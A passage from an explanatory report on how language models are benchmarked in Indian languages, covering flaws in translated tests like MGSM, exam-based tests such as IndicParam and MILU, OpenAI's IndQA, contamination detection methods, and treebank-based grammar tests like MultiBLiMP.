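|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, Telugu | 92.4 | 93.2 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 78.8 | 81.2 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Bengali | 74.0 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 85.6 | 97.2 | 11.6 |

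GPT-5 originally scored 97.6% in English, 17.6 points higher than in French. The new script alone cut this gap to 7.6 points. Adding the new questions cut it to 1.2 points, or three questions out of 250.

Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, gained 46 points in Bengali, 41.2 of them from the new grading script alone. The new questions alone made no real difference, because the old script still rejected Bengali numerals. The original score of 45.2% made the model look very bad at mathematics in Bengali, even though it was solving most of the problems.

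Averaged over all eleven models, the gap fell from 13.0 to 3.8 points in Bengali and from 9.5 to 3.3 in Telugu. Gemma 3 27B strongly affects the Bengali average; without it, the gap fell from 9.0 to 3.3 points. So about two-thirds of the measured gap in both languages came from the test.

### The gaps that remained

The smaller models still did worse in Indian languages after both repairs. GPT-5 Nano missed 6 questions in English and 25 in Telugu, a gap of 7.6 points. At most 31 questions can therefore have different results in the two languages, so the standard error of the gap is at most 2.2 points, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5's three-question gap in French could easily be due to chance.

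However, the way the researchers chose questions to repair favours the strong models. One question had "Thursday" where the English has "Tuesday", but most models worked out what it meant and solved it anyway, so the procedure didn't flag it. The researchers found the error only by reading the question themselves. Similar errors may remain and could mislead a small model like GPT-5 Nano, so they may still account for some of its 7.6-point gap.

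The procedure may also have hidden real weaknesses in the strong models. Suppose a Telugu question was correct but most strong models failed it because of their weak Telugu. The procedure would flag the question, and Gemini would rewrite it in a form that models could solve. The procedure didn't do this for questions that only the weaker models failed. This partly explains why the strong models scored near 100%.

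This objection doesn't apply to the new script, which treats every answer the same way. The script alone removed 10 points of GPT-5's gap in French, so the objection doesn't affect most of that result. It affects the Telugu result more, because nearly all of GPT-5's improvement there came from the new questions. It would be better to have Telugu speakers review all 250 questions without knowing which ones the models had failed.

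Using Gemini as the translator might also favour Gemini. Peter and colleagues consider this effect negligible, since all the strong models now solve nearly every question. But a Greek experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows that the choice of translator can matter. The researchers compared a base model with a version they had trained further on reasoning text generated by a commercial model family. They used the same family to translate GSM8K into Greek.

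On 250 human-translated questions, the base model scored 95.6% and the further-trained model 93.6%. On the machine-translated questions, the base model scored 90.7% and the further-trained model 95.3%. The two sets have different questions, but if one set were harder, both models should have done worse on it. More likely, the further-trained model had adapted to the machine translator's style of Greek. A search for leaked test questions would not find this problem, because the model had not been trained on the questions themselves.

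### Harder or easier than the original

Translation errors generally make a test harder. Thellmann and colleagues ran a regression analysis of eight models and found that a translation error lowers the chance of a correct answer by 6 to 8 percentage points. They controlled for the language, the test, the model and whether the model solved the English original. GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in 63% of cases, and the average effect in those cases was 6.8 points, so the overall loss is about 4.3 points. This is a correlation, and some of it may arise because some questions are hard both to translate and to answer.

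Yet translations by recent language models can make a test easier than human translations do. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), 25 models answered the same questions in English, in an existing human translation and in a new translation by a language model. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, they averaged 98.8% in English, 94.1% with the human translation and 97.7% with the machine translation. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, they averaged 91.2%, 81.2% and 87.1%. Changing only the translation shrank the gap with English from 4.7 to 1.1 points on Belebele and from 10.0 to 4.1 points on XNLI.

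The human translations may contain more errors, as the MGSM correction suggests, or the machine translations may follow the English wording more closely, which would make them easier for models that learned mainly from English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* favours the second explanation, but the scores fit both. If the second is right, a small gap on a machine-translated test overstates how well a model understands people who write naturally in their own language.

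The same uncertainty affects research on better translation methods. Yukhymenko and colleagues had a language model translate each test item several times, keeping the question and answers together. In their most elaborate method, a model ranks the translations several times, presented in a different order each time, and then corrects the best one. They used this and a simpler method to translate popular tests into eight European languages. Small models scored higher on the new translations than on the old ones, by an average of 3.4 points on Winogrande and 0.9 on MMLU.

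These higher scores could come from better translations, as the team infers, or from new wording that is closer to English. In a separate and more convincing comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as judge and preferred the new Ukrainian translation of MMLU in 62% of cases and the Global MMLU version in 14%. But in Bulgarian, all four models did better on a Winogrande translation made with the help of professional translators than on the automatic one.

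### The case for parallel tests

Despite these faults, translated tests have the important advantage of being parallel, meaning that the same items exist in every language. If a model answers a question correctly in English but not in French, a researcher can check the French version against the English for translation errors. Peter and colleagues found the faults in MGSM this way. Researchers can't do this with a French exam written from scratch, because it has no English version.

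Parallel items also make scores comparable across languages, whereas a Marathi university exam may simply be harder than an English one.

Translated tests can also rank models correctly even when the models' scores are too low. Thellmann and colleagues estimated how their eight models would have ranked without translation errors and found almost no change. But their regression assumes that an error lowers every model's score by about the same amount, so the estimated ranking was unlikely to differ much.

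The MGSM scores provide a more direct test. In Telugu, where most of the faults were in the questions, the seven lowest-scoring models stayed in almost the same order after the repairs. In French, the faulty script distorted the ranking because models write numbers in different ways, and it lowered some models' scores far more than others. GPT-5 was originally tenth out of eleven, almost seven points behind Gemma 3 27B. After the repairs, it was slightly ahead of Gemma and within two points of the top score.

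A translated test may rank models differently from a test written originally in the language. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann and colleagues) compares machine-translated MMLU with tests written in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian. Agreement was closest for tests based on a school or university curriculum, which put about 94% of model pairs in the same order as translated MMLU did. For a test of facts about Sweden, the figure was about 75%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

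Large models tend to beat small ones on any test, so the researchers also checked whether a model's translated score helps predict its scores on other tests once its size and command of the language are known. The translated score clearly helped for a set of Swedish university entrance and professional exams, but it added nothing detectable for the test of facts about Sweden. That test is the only one without multiple-choice answers, so the format may be part of the reason.

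No one has yet published the same comparison for Indian languages. If the pattern holds, a translated test is a reasonable way to choose a model for teaching algebra in Marathi but a poor way to choose one for answering questions about local government in Maharashtra. *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (Kamath, Singla and colleagues, 2025) combines human-checked translations with material written from scratch in five Hindi tests.

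## Tests written in Indian languages: exam papers and expert questions

A test translated from English will not contain a question about Marathi theatre. Researchers who want such questions can collect old papers from exams that Indians already take, or pay experts to write new ones. Exam papers come with an official answer key but cover only exam subjects. Experts cost more, but they can write about food, films or temple architecture, and they can ask for written answers instead of multiple-choice ones.

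### IndicParam

IndicParam, an exam benchmark by Maheshwari and colleagues, has 13,207 multiple-choice questions in twelve sets, one for each of 11 languages and one that mixes Sanskrit with English. All the questions come from UGC-NET papers from 2012 to 2018. The exam covers about 85 subjects, but the team used only its linguistics and literature papers. One Sanskrit question quotes the rule that a council should have twelve ministers and asks which of four ancient schools of thought held this view.

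Many people who speak Nepali or Odia every day would fail questions at this level, and the IndicParam paper gives no human score for comparison. It also has no English version of the questions, so readers cannot use IndicParam alone to calculate the gap between a model's scores in English and in these languages.

The team used one text-recognition program for Devanagari and another for Gujarati and Odia. The second made more mistakes, and specialists had to correct much more of its output by hand. A senior reviewer then compared every question with the original paper. Annotators earned $1 for every ten questions, or about $1,320 for the whole benchmark. The final check found an error rate of 0.68% across all languages combined, so the Gujarati and Odia questions may still contain more errors than the rest.

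Annotators also labelled each question as either a language question (about grammar or linguistics) or a knowledge question (about facts). The table shows the accuracy of two models in percent. The last column shows GPT-5's accuracy on the knowledge questions alone. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Set | Questions | Share of language questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | GPT-5, knowledge only |
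|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanskrit-English | 971 | 11.5% | 80.3 | 64.6 | 66.3 |
| Sanskrit | 1,315 | 20.7% | 72.4 | 54.8 | 57.8 |
| Rajasthani | 1,190 | 27.8% | 66.6 | 44.6 | 40.8 |
| Odia | 577 | 20.3% | 64.5 | 48.7 | 44.1 |
| Marathi | 1,245 | 4.7% | 55.7 | 48.4 | 47.7 |
| Dogri | 1,027 | 18.3% | 54.2 | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| Maithili | 1,286 | 10.1% | 54.0 | 43.4 | 41.4 |
| Santali | 873 | 11.3% | 52.9 | 40.4 | 40.1 |
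| Nepali | 1,038 | 18.8% | 52.0 | 43.4 | 41.5 |
| Gujarati | 1,044 | 0.6% | 51.7 | 40.0 | 40.1 |
| Konkani | 1,328 | 2.5% | 48.4 | 39.0 | 38.5 |
| Bodo | 1,313 | – | 48.1 | 31.6 | – |

On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 58%, GPT-5 45%, DeepSeek-V3.2 43.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 42.7%. The other 16 models scored below 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are cheaper models in their families, so Google's and Anthropic's best models of 2025 might have done better.

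All these scores include lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (4*p* − 1)/3.

By this estimate, Gemini answered 44% of the questions correctly without guessing, and GPT-5 27%. In Bodo, GPT-5's figure was only 9%. The estimates are rough, because a model can often rule out one or two options even when it can't identify the answer.

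### Why IndicParam cannot rank the languages

Maheshwari and colleagues single out Bodo and Santali as the most under-represented languages and point out that no model exceeds 53% in either. Bodo does have the lowest scores, with five of the 20 models within two standard errors of random guessing. But Santali ranks in the middle for most models, and Gemini scores lower in Nepali, Gujarati and Konkani than in Santali. The 20 models average 36.5% in Santali and 32.9% in Gujarati, although FineWeb2 has more than a thousand times as many words in Gujarati. This is probably because the Gujarati exam papers are harder.

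The mix of questions also differs. Models usually do better on language questions than on knowledge questions, so a set with many language questions tends to produce a higher overall score. GPT-5 averages 54.5% on language and 46.3% on knowledge, excluding Gujarati, which has only six language questions.

This accounts for most of the difference between Rajasthani and Gujarati in GPT-5's results. GPT-5 scores 4.6 points higher in Rajasthani overall, but only 0.7 points higher on knowledge questions. It also scores slightly higher in Odia than in Marathi overall, but 3.6 points lower on knowledge questions. The mix of questions matters less for Gemini, which scores 14.9 points higher in Rajasthani than in Gujarati overall and 12.2 points higher on knowledge questions.

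Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that models do well in Rajasthani because it is close to Hindi. That would fit Gemini's results in Rajasthani, but Gemini scores 12.6 points lower in Maithili, which is also related to Hindi and uses the same script.

The labels are doubtful too. A Gujarati sample question and a Konkani one both ask about the grammatical type of a compound word. Both are labelled "knowledge", although the paper's definition puts grammar under "language". A Maithili question about the dominant mood of a poem is labelled "language". Some of the difference between 0.6% in Gujarati and 28% in Rajasthani may come from how annotators sorted the questions.

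One sample question in the Sanskrit-English set appears in Sanskrit, then Hindi, then English, so a model that can't read Sanskrit could still understand it. This may help explain why models score highest on this set.

Some exam papers also use harder formats. About 98% of the Maithili questions are ordinary multiple choice, compared with 37% in Bodo and 22% in Dogri. The others ask candidates to match two lists, put books in order of publication, or judge both a claim and the reason given for it. If GPT-5 got its usual score on each format, it would score about three points lower in Bodo than in Maithili. The actual difference is nearly 12 points, so the formats explain only a small part of its low Bodo score. Bodo has no separate figures for language questions, which are easier. But a lack of such questions can't explain the low score either, because it is also well below GPT-5's score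 on the knowledge questions in every other language.

The test settings probably made some models look worse than they were. A natural way to put four novels in order is to write down their dates first, but the open-weight models were limited to 50 tokens, which left little or no room to do so. The paper doesn't report thinking settings for GPT-5 or Gemini, so these could also explain part of the 13-point difference between them.

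At least one published score is wrong. Maheshwari and colleagues report that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B scored 28.4% overall in Gujarati but 35.9% on the knowledge questions, which make up 99.4% of the Gujarati set. Even if the model had missed all six language questions, its overall score would be 35.7%.

### MILU

All 20 models in IndicParam's published results date from 2025 or earlier. MILU has newer results. It also uses Indian exam questions but covers far more than literature, with about 79,000 questions on 41 subjects in 11 languages, including English. Researchers at IBM released it in 2024, according to IBM's *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?*.

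MILU contained thousands of faulty questions. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, the paper by NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, describes questions about a missing chart and answer options that refer to missing numbered statements. The team removed 3,567 questions that it couldn't fix and repaired another 751, together about 5% of the test. Of the faulty questions, 1,007 had translation defects, so some of this supposedly native test was translated. Indian examiners may have made some of those translations, since they often print papers in more than one language.

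Three models scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the cleaned version, MILU-1.5, and the gains were larger in languages where the team had fixed more questions. About 5% of the questions had been faulty, so a gain this small implies that the models were already getting credit for roughly half of them, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Some faults were presumably harmless, and the answer options can give clues, but models that had memorized the exam papers could also answer questions with missing parts.

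NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested ten open-weight models on MILU-1.5 in 2026, and the models scored from 69% to 90%. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 78.7% on MILU-1.5 but below 45% in every language of IndicParam, where it was run with thinking off. The two tests differ in subjects, languages and settings, so a model's accuracy on Indian exam questions can depend heavily on which test is used and how it is run.

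All ten models scored higher in English than they did on average in the Indian languages. However, MILU's English questions are not simply translations of the others, so they may also be easier.

### BhashaBench and the makers of the tests

BhashaBench tests professional knowledge in Hindi and English, using questions from exams in agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. It was made by BharatGen, a research group based at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay that also builds the Param language models. In the original results, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 76% on law and 60% on Ayurveda, and models generally did better in English than in Hindi. The Ayurveda questions test whether a model knows the tradition, not whether it gives sound medical advice.

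Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, warn against treating IndicParam as a fully independent test of Indian models because some of its authors also work at BharatGen. Agarwal and Jain also found that no test in Indian languages is in common use among Indian developers. The startup Sarvam reports a MILU score for its smaller model, Sarvam-30B, but not for Sarvam-105B. Its competitor Krutrim reports results on a different test, BharatBench.

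Outside testing can fill such gaps. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat measured 84.4% for a version of Sarvam-105B on MILU-1.5 and 74.7% for Sarvam-30B. But the top score in their comparison, 90.1%, went to NVIDIA's own Nemotron model, and IBM likewise reports that its Granite models beat comparable ones on a version of MILU. An official answer key leaves little room for favouritism in marking, but a company still chooses which tests to run, which rivals to include and how much reasoning to allow each model.

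### IndQA

OpenAI instead hired experts to write questions. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of 2,278 questions by 261 people from across India, including a Telugu screenwriter, the editor of a Kannada dictionary and a chess grandmaster. The questions cover ten subjects, such as food, law, religion and sport. The 12 languages include English and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English that is common in conversation, but none of the seven that Maheshwari and colleagues class as extremely low-resource.

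A model writes its own answer to each question. The expert who wrote the question has listed criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid, each worth a set number of points. A language model then judges which criteria the answer meets. Suppose four criteria are worth 8, 6, 4 and 2 points. An answer that meets the first and third earns 12 of 20 points, or 60%. Guessing earns very little on such a test, whereas it averages 25% on a four-option test, where a score of 35% is only ten percentage points above guessing.

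Before adding a question to IndQA, OpenAI tried it on its own strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5). It kept the question only if most of them failed to give an acceptable answer. This leaves room for future models to improve, but it also means that low scores are partly a result of how the questions were selected. A model that scores 35% might answer most everyday questions about Indian food or law correctly.

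The selection also distorts comparisons between companies, as OpenAI acknowledges. A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Imagine three OpenAI models that each answer 70% of questions correctly, with mistakes that are independent of each other. The company keeps a question if at least two of the three fail. This happens with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

On the remaining questions, each of the three models is right only when the other two are both wrong, so it scores 0.7 × 0.3² / 0.216, or 29%. A fourth model that is equally accurate, and whose mistakes are also independent, would still score 70%.

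The real effect must be much smaller, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for others. But it also affects OpenAI's own progress chart. A new OpenAI model that was not used to choose the questions could score higher than its predecessors without being any better. This makes IndQA less reliable for tracking progress within one family of models, which is how OpenAI plans to use it.

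GPT-5 scored below 40% on IndQA at launch, according to the website Parameter. That figure is more than a year old, so it is poor evidence about current models. None of the Indian developers surveyed by Agarwal and Jain reports an IndQA score, and NVIDIA and AI4Bharat don't include it in their suite.

IndQA is also too small for fine comparisons. It averages 190 questions per language, so a score of 35% in one language has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. A single subject in one language, such as sport in Odia, has only about 19 questions, so the standard error can reach 11 points. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across languages, since each language has its own questions.

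### Separating knowledge from language

OpenAI provides an English translation of every IndQA question so that others can check the items. Testing models on both versions would help to separate missing knowledge from weak command of the original language.

*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) makes this comparison possible for short factual questions. AI agents drafted and checked 3,471 questions about India in English, people verified them, and the test includes them in 20 languages. Because the questions were first written in English, the Indian-language versions are not native in the strict sense.

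NVIDIA and AI4Bharat also ran this test, using a language model to grade the answers. All ten models scored higher in English than in the Indian languages, by 3 to 25 points. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 65.4% in English and 61.8% in the Indian languages. If the translations are sound and the grading is equally strict in every language, most of that model's errors come from gaps in its factual knowledge, and switching language lowers its score by less than four points. Language is a much bigger problem for the smaller Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, which scored 52.9% in English and 28.2% in the Indian languages.

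### How questions leak

Parameter argues that IndQA needs public data and open leaderboards so that others can check the results. But once the questions are public, developers may train on them, even by accident.

Exam questions like those from UGC-NET have this problem from the start because they were public before anyone made them into a benchmark. The questions cleaned by Maheshwari and colleagues are now also on the Indian government's AI data platform. Maheshwari and colleagues call the collection new because no earlier benchmark had used it, but a model could have read the same questions in the original exam papers. Some of those exam papers had no selectable text, so software collecting web pages is less likely to have picked up their contents.

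Uppadhyay and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that leaks cross languages. In that work, a model that had memorized a test in one language scored higher on versions of it in other languages. Searching the training data for the exact Hindi wording would miss such a leak.

### Looking for leaks

Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to infer contamination from how a model behaves. Uppadhyay and colleagues used two methods to check for contamination in seven open-weight models, none with more than 32 billion parameters.

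The STAMP method compares a model's performance on the original wording of each question with its performance on paraphrases, nine per question, written by the large model Qwen-3.5 397B. A model that has never seen the test should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorized it should do better on the original. For each model and language, the team ran a statistical test and flagged the result if the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance was below 5%.

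The other method, the Data Contamination Quiz (DCQ), tests whether a model can recognize a question's original wording. GPT-4.1 made four altered versions of each question by replacing words with synonyms. The tested model first chooses among these four and "none of these", without the original, which shows whether it tends to pick certain positions on the list. The original is then placed in positions the model tends not to pick. If the model picks it anyway, it may have memorized the wording. The researchers used 100 questions per language in each dataset and put the chance level at 20%.

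| Benchmark | Released | STAMP: model-language pairs flagged | DCQ: originals recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | October 2022 | 35 of 77 (45.5%) | 30.9% |
| MILU | November 2024 | 0 of 77 (0%) | 21.7% |
| IndicParam | November 2025 | 3 of 69 (4.3%) | 14.7% |

For MGSM, the translated word problems, both methods suggest a leak. The DCQ figure is 44.0% in English and averages 29.6% in the other languages, so models seem to have memorized the English questions best. The seven models did not include GPT-5 or Gemini, whose MGSM scores changed greatly after the repairs by Peter and colleagues.

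The low figures for MILU and IndicParam are harder to interpret. With a 5% threshold, STAMP should wrongly flag about 5% of clean cases, so three flags in 69 cases is roughly what one would expect if nothing had leaked. Zero in 77 is surprisingly few, because a clean test would produce no flags only about 2% of the time if the results were independent.

The problem is clearer on FLORES, a translation test that Uppadhyay and colleagues also checked. STAMP flagged 15 of 1,252 cases, fewer than the roughly 63 false alarms expected by chance. Earlier studies using other methods had found signs of contamination in all seven models they tested on FLORES. Qwen's paraphrases may be slightly easier for models than the human originals, which would hide some of the advantage a model gets from having memorized the original wording.

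The models' release dates also limit what the IndicParam result shows. Six of the seven models came out before IndicParam, so their training data could have included the exam papers but not the published dataset. A model trained in 2026 could have trained on both, so the low figure isn't evidence about such a model.

DCQ also has problems. IndicParam's 14.7% is below the supposed chance level of 20%, probably because the researchers place the original where a model is least likely to choose it. A model that guesses by position then scores below 20%. But Gemma 3 12B picked the original 36% of the time in IndicParam, which appeared eight months after the model. Gemma's training data may have included the exam papers, or the model may just favour an examiner's natural wording over GPT-4.1's synonyms.

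The quiz also includes the dataset's name, which alone can change the result. Uppadhyay and colleagues gave models the same 100 English questions under two names, MGSM and AfriMGSM. The recognition rate changed by one point for one model but by 23 points for Gemma 3 12B. The seven-point difference between MILU and IndicParam could therefore easily come from something other than a leak.

### Why a low reading may mean a weak detector

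Both methods need a language model that can rewrite questions well in the language being tested. If Qwen writes poor Santali, some of its paraphrases will be confusing and others may change the answer. The differences between originals and paraphrases then become noisy, and STAMP may miss a real leak. If most of the bad paraphrases are harder than the originals, STAMP could also report a leak that doesn't exist.

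DCQ needs altered versions that differ enough from the original for a model to tell them apart. GPT-4.1 changed 48.1% of the text in English Global MMLU, by Uppadhyay and colleagues' measure, but only 5.8% in the Amharic version of AfriMGSM. In eight of the 85 dataset-language combinations, the versions were so similar that the quiz was almost impossible, even for a model that had memorized the questions.

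The error is easy to overlook because the result looks plausible. Languages with little text online probably do have fewer leaked questions. But the detectors are also weakest in those languages, so they would find few leaks whether or not there were many.

Researchers could test the detectors by deliberately training a small model on half of IndicParam's Santali questions and checking whether STAMP and DCQ flag only that half. If they don't, their low readings in Santali aren't evidence that models haven't seen the questions. Repeating the experiment in Marathi would show whether the detectors work better in a language with more text.

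Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 recent model releases and found that developers reported testing for contamination in only three. None of those tests covered leaks from one language to another.

A simpler safeguard for exam questions is to add the newest papers each year and report scores on them separately. UGC-NET takes place twice a year, but IndicParam includes no papers after 2018. A model can't have memorized a paper written after its training ended, so the result wouldn't depend on a detector. A sudden drop in scores on the new papers would suggest that models had memorized the old ones, unless the exam had become harder.

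## What lemmatizers and taggers do in testing, and what is lost without them

A model can do well on a Marathi exam without writing any Marathi, because each answer is a single letter. To test whether a model knows the grammar, researchers use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, where only one sentence is correct. "The teacher is good" and "The teacher are good" form a minimal pair in English. The model gets the point if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50% on average.

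Linguists can write such pairs by hand. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian test, has about ten handwritten pairs for each construction. For BLiMP, the English test that established the format, software generated 67 sets of 1,000 pairs from sentence templates and a grammatically labelled word list. To make pairs from ordinary text, software must find the subject and verb and look up the verb's other forms. Treebanks, taggers and lemmatizers provide this information. A language without them has no such test unless someone writes it by hand.

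### How MultiBLiMP makes a pair

The largest test of this kind is *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025). It has 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, all of which test subject-verb agreement in number, gender or person. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* draws on two public collections. Universal Dependencies (UD) is a set of treebanks that use the same labels in every language, and the release used here had 296 treebanks in 168 languages. UniMorph lists word forms in 183 languages with their lemmas and features. For example, it lists the English form "saw" under the verb "see" and also under the noun and the verb "saw".

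A treebank entry for the Hindi sentence *laṛkī dauṛtī hai* ("the girl runs") links *laṛkī* ("girl") to *dauṛtī* ("runs") as its subject. The software searches for links of this kind. It skips sentences with typos or foreign words, and subjects joined by "and", which can have conflicting features.

The software then checks whether the language really requires agreement, using counts from the treebank. For plural subjects, the agreement probability is

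P(verb is plural | subject is plural, word order).

This is the number of plural subjects with a plural verb, divided by the number of plural subjects whose verb is marked for number. The table gives the results for Dutch and Turkish when the subject comes before the verb.

| Subject | Dutch verbs that match | Turkish verbs that match |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Singular | 98.8% | 97.5% |

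In Turkish, *oğlanlar yürüyorlar* and *oğlanlar yürüyor* both mean "the boys are walking", although the second has a singular verb. A test pair with the second as the error would penalize a model for writing normal Turkish. The software therefore drops Turkish pairs with plural subjects and keeps those with singular ones.

A type of agreement passes this check if the probability is significantly above 90%. The team discards types whose probability is significantly below 90%, but keeps those with too little data to tell. Even if every verb matched its subject, a type would need at least 22 examples to pass (0.9²² is just under 0.1, the team's significance threshold), and more after a correction for running many tests. In 14 of the 101 languages, no type of agreement passed, so all the pairs in those languages rest on unconfirmed rules.

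Next, the software looks up a form that will make the sentence ungrammatical. *Dauṛtī* has the lemma *dauṛnā*, "to run", and its features include "feminine, singular". The entry with the same lemma and features, but with "masculine" instead of "feminine", is *dauṛtā*. Substituting it gives the incorrect *laṛkī dauṛtā hai*.

Finally, the team keeps at most 100 pairs of each type and favours rarer kinds of sentence. Suppose that the subject and verb are adjacent in 80% of the sentences, and another noun comes between them in 20%, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Each sentence of the rarer kind is then four times as likely to be chosen as one of the common kind. This step reduced 1.4 million pairs to 128,321.

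### Results for Indian languages

Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models. The table shows the nine Indian languages in the test, with English for comparison. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was one of the two best overall. The Goldfish models are small, each trained on at most 1 GB of text in a single language.

| Language | Pairs | Llama 3 70B | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanskrit | 4,442 | 81.4% | 78.5% |
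| Hindi | 1,447 | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Urdu | 550 | 97.5% | 96.4% |
| Marathi | 460 | 85.4% | 95.2% |
| Tamil | 382 | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Kangri | 86 | 74.4% | – |
| Bhojpuri | 34 | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| Bengali | 21 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Gujarati | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| English | 770 | 99.0% | 96.4% |

Sanskrit, which very few people speak as their mother tongue, accounts for 60% of the Indian pairs. Bengali, one of the country's largest languages, has 21. The number of pairs depends on how much text scholars have annotated, and they have annotated a lot of Sanskrit.

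Llama has no measured gap between English and Hindi on this test, but it scores 13.6 points lower in Marathi. Faulty pairs can't explain most of that drop, because the small Marathi model gets 95.2% of the same pairs right. Some of Llama's errors may come from how its tokenizer splits Marathi words. Jumelet and colleagues found that models make more errors when the correct verb form has more tokens than the wrong one.

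The Marathi result is also less precise than expected from 460 pairs. The UD treebank for Marathi has only about 466 sentences, and one sentence can produce several pairs, as when "he is" becomes both "he are" and "he am". The scores for Bhojpuri, Bengali and Gujarati provide very little information. The standard error for Bhojpuri is 6.5 points, and a single mistake in Gujarati would lower the score by 14 points.

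Models may also have been trained on the correct sentences, because these come from published treebanks. This contamination would raise scores most in languages whose treebank texts are widely available online.

Kannada, Odia, Punjabi, Assamese, Santali, Bodo, Dogri, Konkani and Maithili have no pairs. Telugu has none either, although it has a UD treebank, so a treebank alone is not always enough to produce them.

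### Where a simple agreement rule fails

In Hindi, the verb sometimes agrees with the object instead of the subject, as it does in the Marathi question about Vijay Tendulkar's plays. Linguists call this pattern split ergativity. A rule that the verb always agrees with the subject therefore works in English but not in Hindi. In the examples below, "boy" is masculine and "bread" is feminine.

| Hindi | Meaning | Form of the verb |
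|---|---|---|
| *laṛkā roṭī khātā hai* | The boy eats bread | masculine, like "boy" |
| *laṛke ne roṭī khāī* | The boy ate bread | feminine, like "bread" |
| *laṛke ne roṭī ko khāyā* | The boy ate the bread | masculine by default |

The second sentence is perfective, meaning it presents the action as complete. In such sentences, the subject of a verb with an object takes the marker *ne*, and the verb agrees with the object. If the object has the marker *ko*, as in the third sentence, the verb agrees with neither noun and takes the masculine singular form.

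Suppose software fills the template "boy *ne* bread ate" and makes the verb agree with "boy". It will label *laṛke ne roṭī khāyā* correct and *laṛke ne roṭī khāī* incorrect, which is backwards. If one item in ten is reversed like this, a model with perfect Hindi scores 90%, while one that has learned the false rule is marked right on all the reversed items.

MultiBLiMP avoids this error because it starts with sentences that people wrote, so the form it treats as correct is usually correct. But it doesn't separate Hindi sentences by aspect (whether the action is complete, habitual or in progress), so Llama's 99.3% doesn't show how well the model handles the switch from subject to object.

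In *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024) tested part of this rule. They compiled about 300 Hindi words with grammatical labels, and software combined the words into 1,000 pairs for each of six sentence types. A model should give a higher probability to a perfective verb after a subject with *ne*, and to a habitual verb after a subject without it. Ten native speakers checked a sample of the pairs. The models, all now old, averaged 87.3% accuracy.

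Google's multilingual BERT preferred the habitual verb even after *ne*, and scored below chance on those sentences. The frequency of habitual verbs in Hindi probably wasn't the reason, since Kryvosheieva and Levy found 515 of them in a UD treebank, compared with 641 perfective verbs. A treebank is useful here for explaining errors as well as for making test items.

Urdu has the same agreement rules, and Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues (2025) cover them in *UrBLiMP*, along with nine other areas of grammar. They started with an Urdu treebank of 7,854 sentences, but it had too few examples of the constructions they wanted. So they searched 735 million tokens of unannotated text for suitable patterns and cleaned the results by hand. The test has 5,696 pairs, and native speakers chose the intended sentence about 96% of the time.

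Llama 3 70B scored 96.4% on the split-ergativity pairs but only 87.1% on subject-verb agreement, compared with 97.5% for Urdu in MultiBLiMP. The two tests compute their scores slightly differently, but their different sentences probably explain more of the gap. Many models failed on a sentence in which a female teacher teaches a lesson, sits comfortably on a chair and then sleeps. The verb "sleeps" has to be feminine to agree with "teacher", which comes many words earlier.

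### An early Indian test

Hindi had a grammar test built from a treebank well before these. *Vyākarana* (Patil, Dhillon and colleagues, 2021) turned a Hindi treebank of 16,647 sentences, and a much smaller Tamil one, into grammatical but meaningless sentences. The software replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each sentence with words that had the same grammatical labels in other sentences. "Neha eats mangoes and Tom eats apples" became "Riya drinks kites and John draws stones".

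The nonsense sentences prevent a model from relying on meaning. In an ordinary sentence, a model might choose the right verb because mangoes and eating often occur together, but it can't do that with kites and drinking. About 70% of the gender-marked words in the treebank were masculine, so the team also made versions of each sentence with different genders, which brought the share down to 52%.

The test has four tasks: labelling parts of speech, labelling grammatical case, estimating how deeply the parts of a sentence are nested, and predicting a verb's gender and number from the words before it. The team trained a small classifier for each task on the model's internal representations of the text. On the verb task, multilingual BERT's score fell from 0.71 on real sentences to 0.60 on nonsense. Some of that drop may have occurred because the classifier had only half as many training sentences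 in the nonsense version.

Two models built for Indian languages, IndicBERT and MuRIL, did worse on average than multilingual BERT. These models are long out of date, but the method still works for any language with a reliable treebank.

### What exists in 2026

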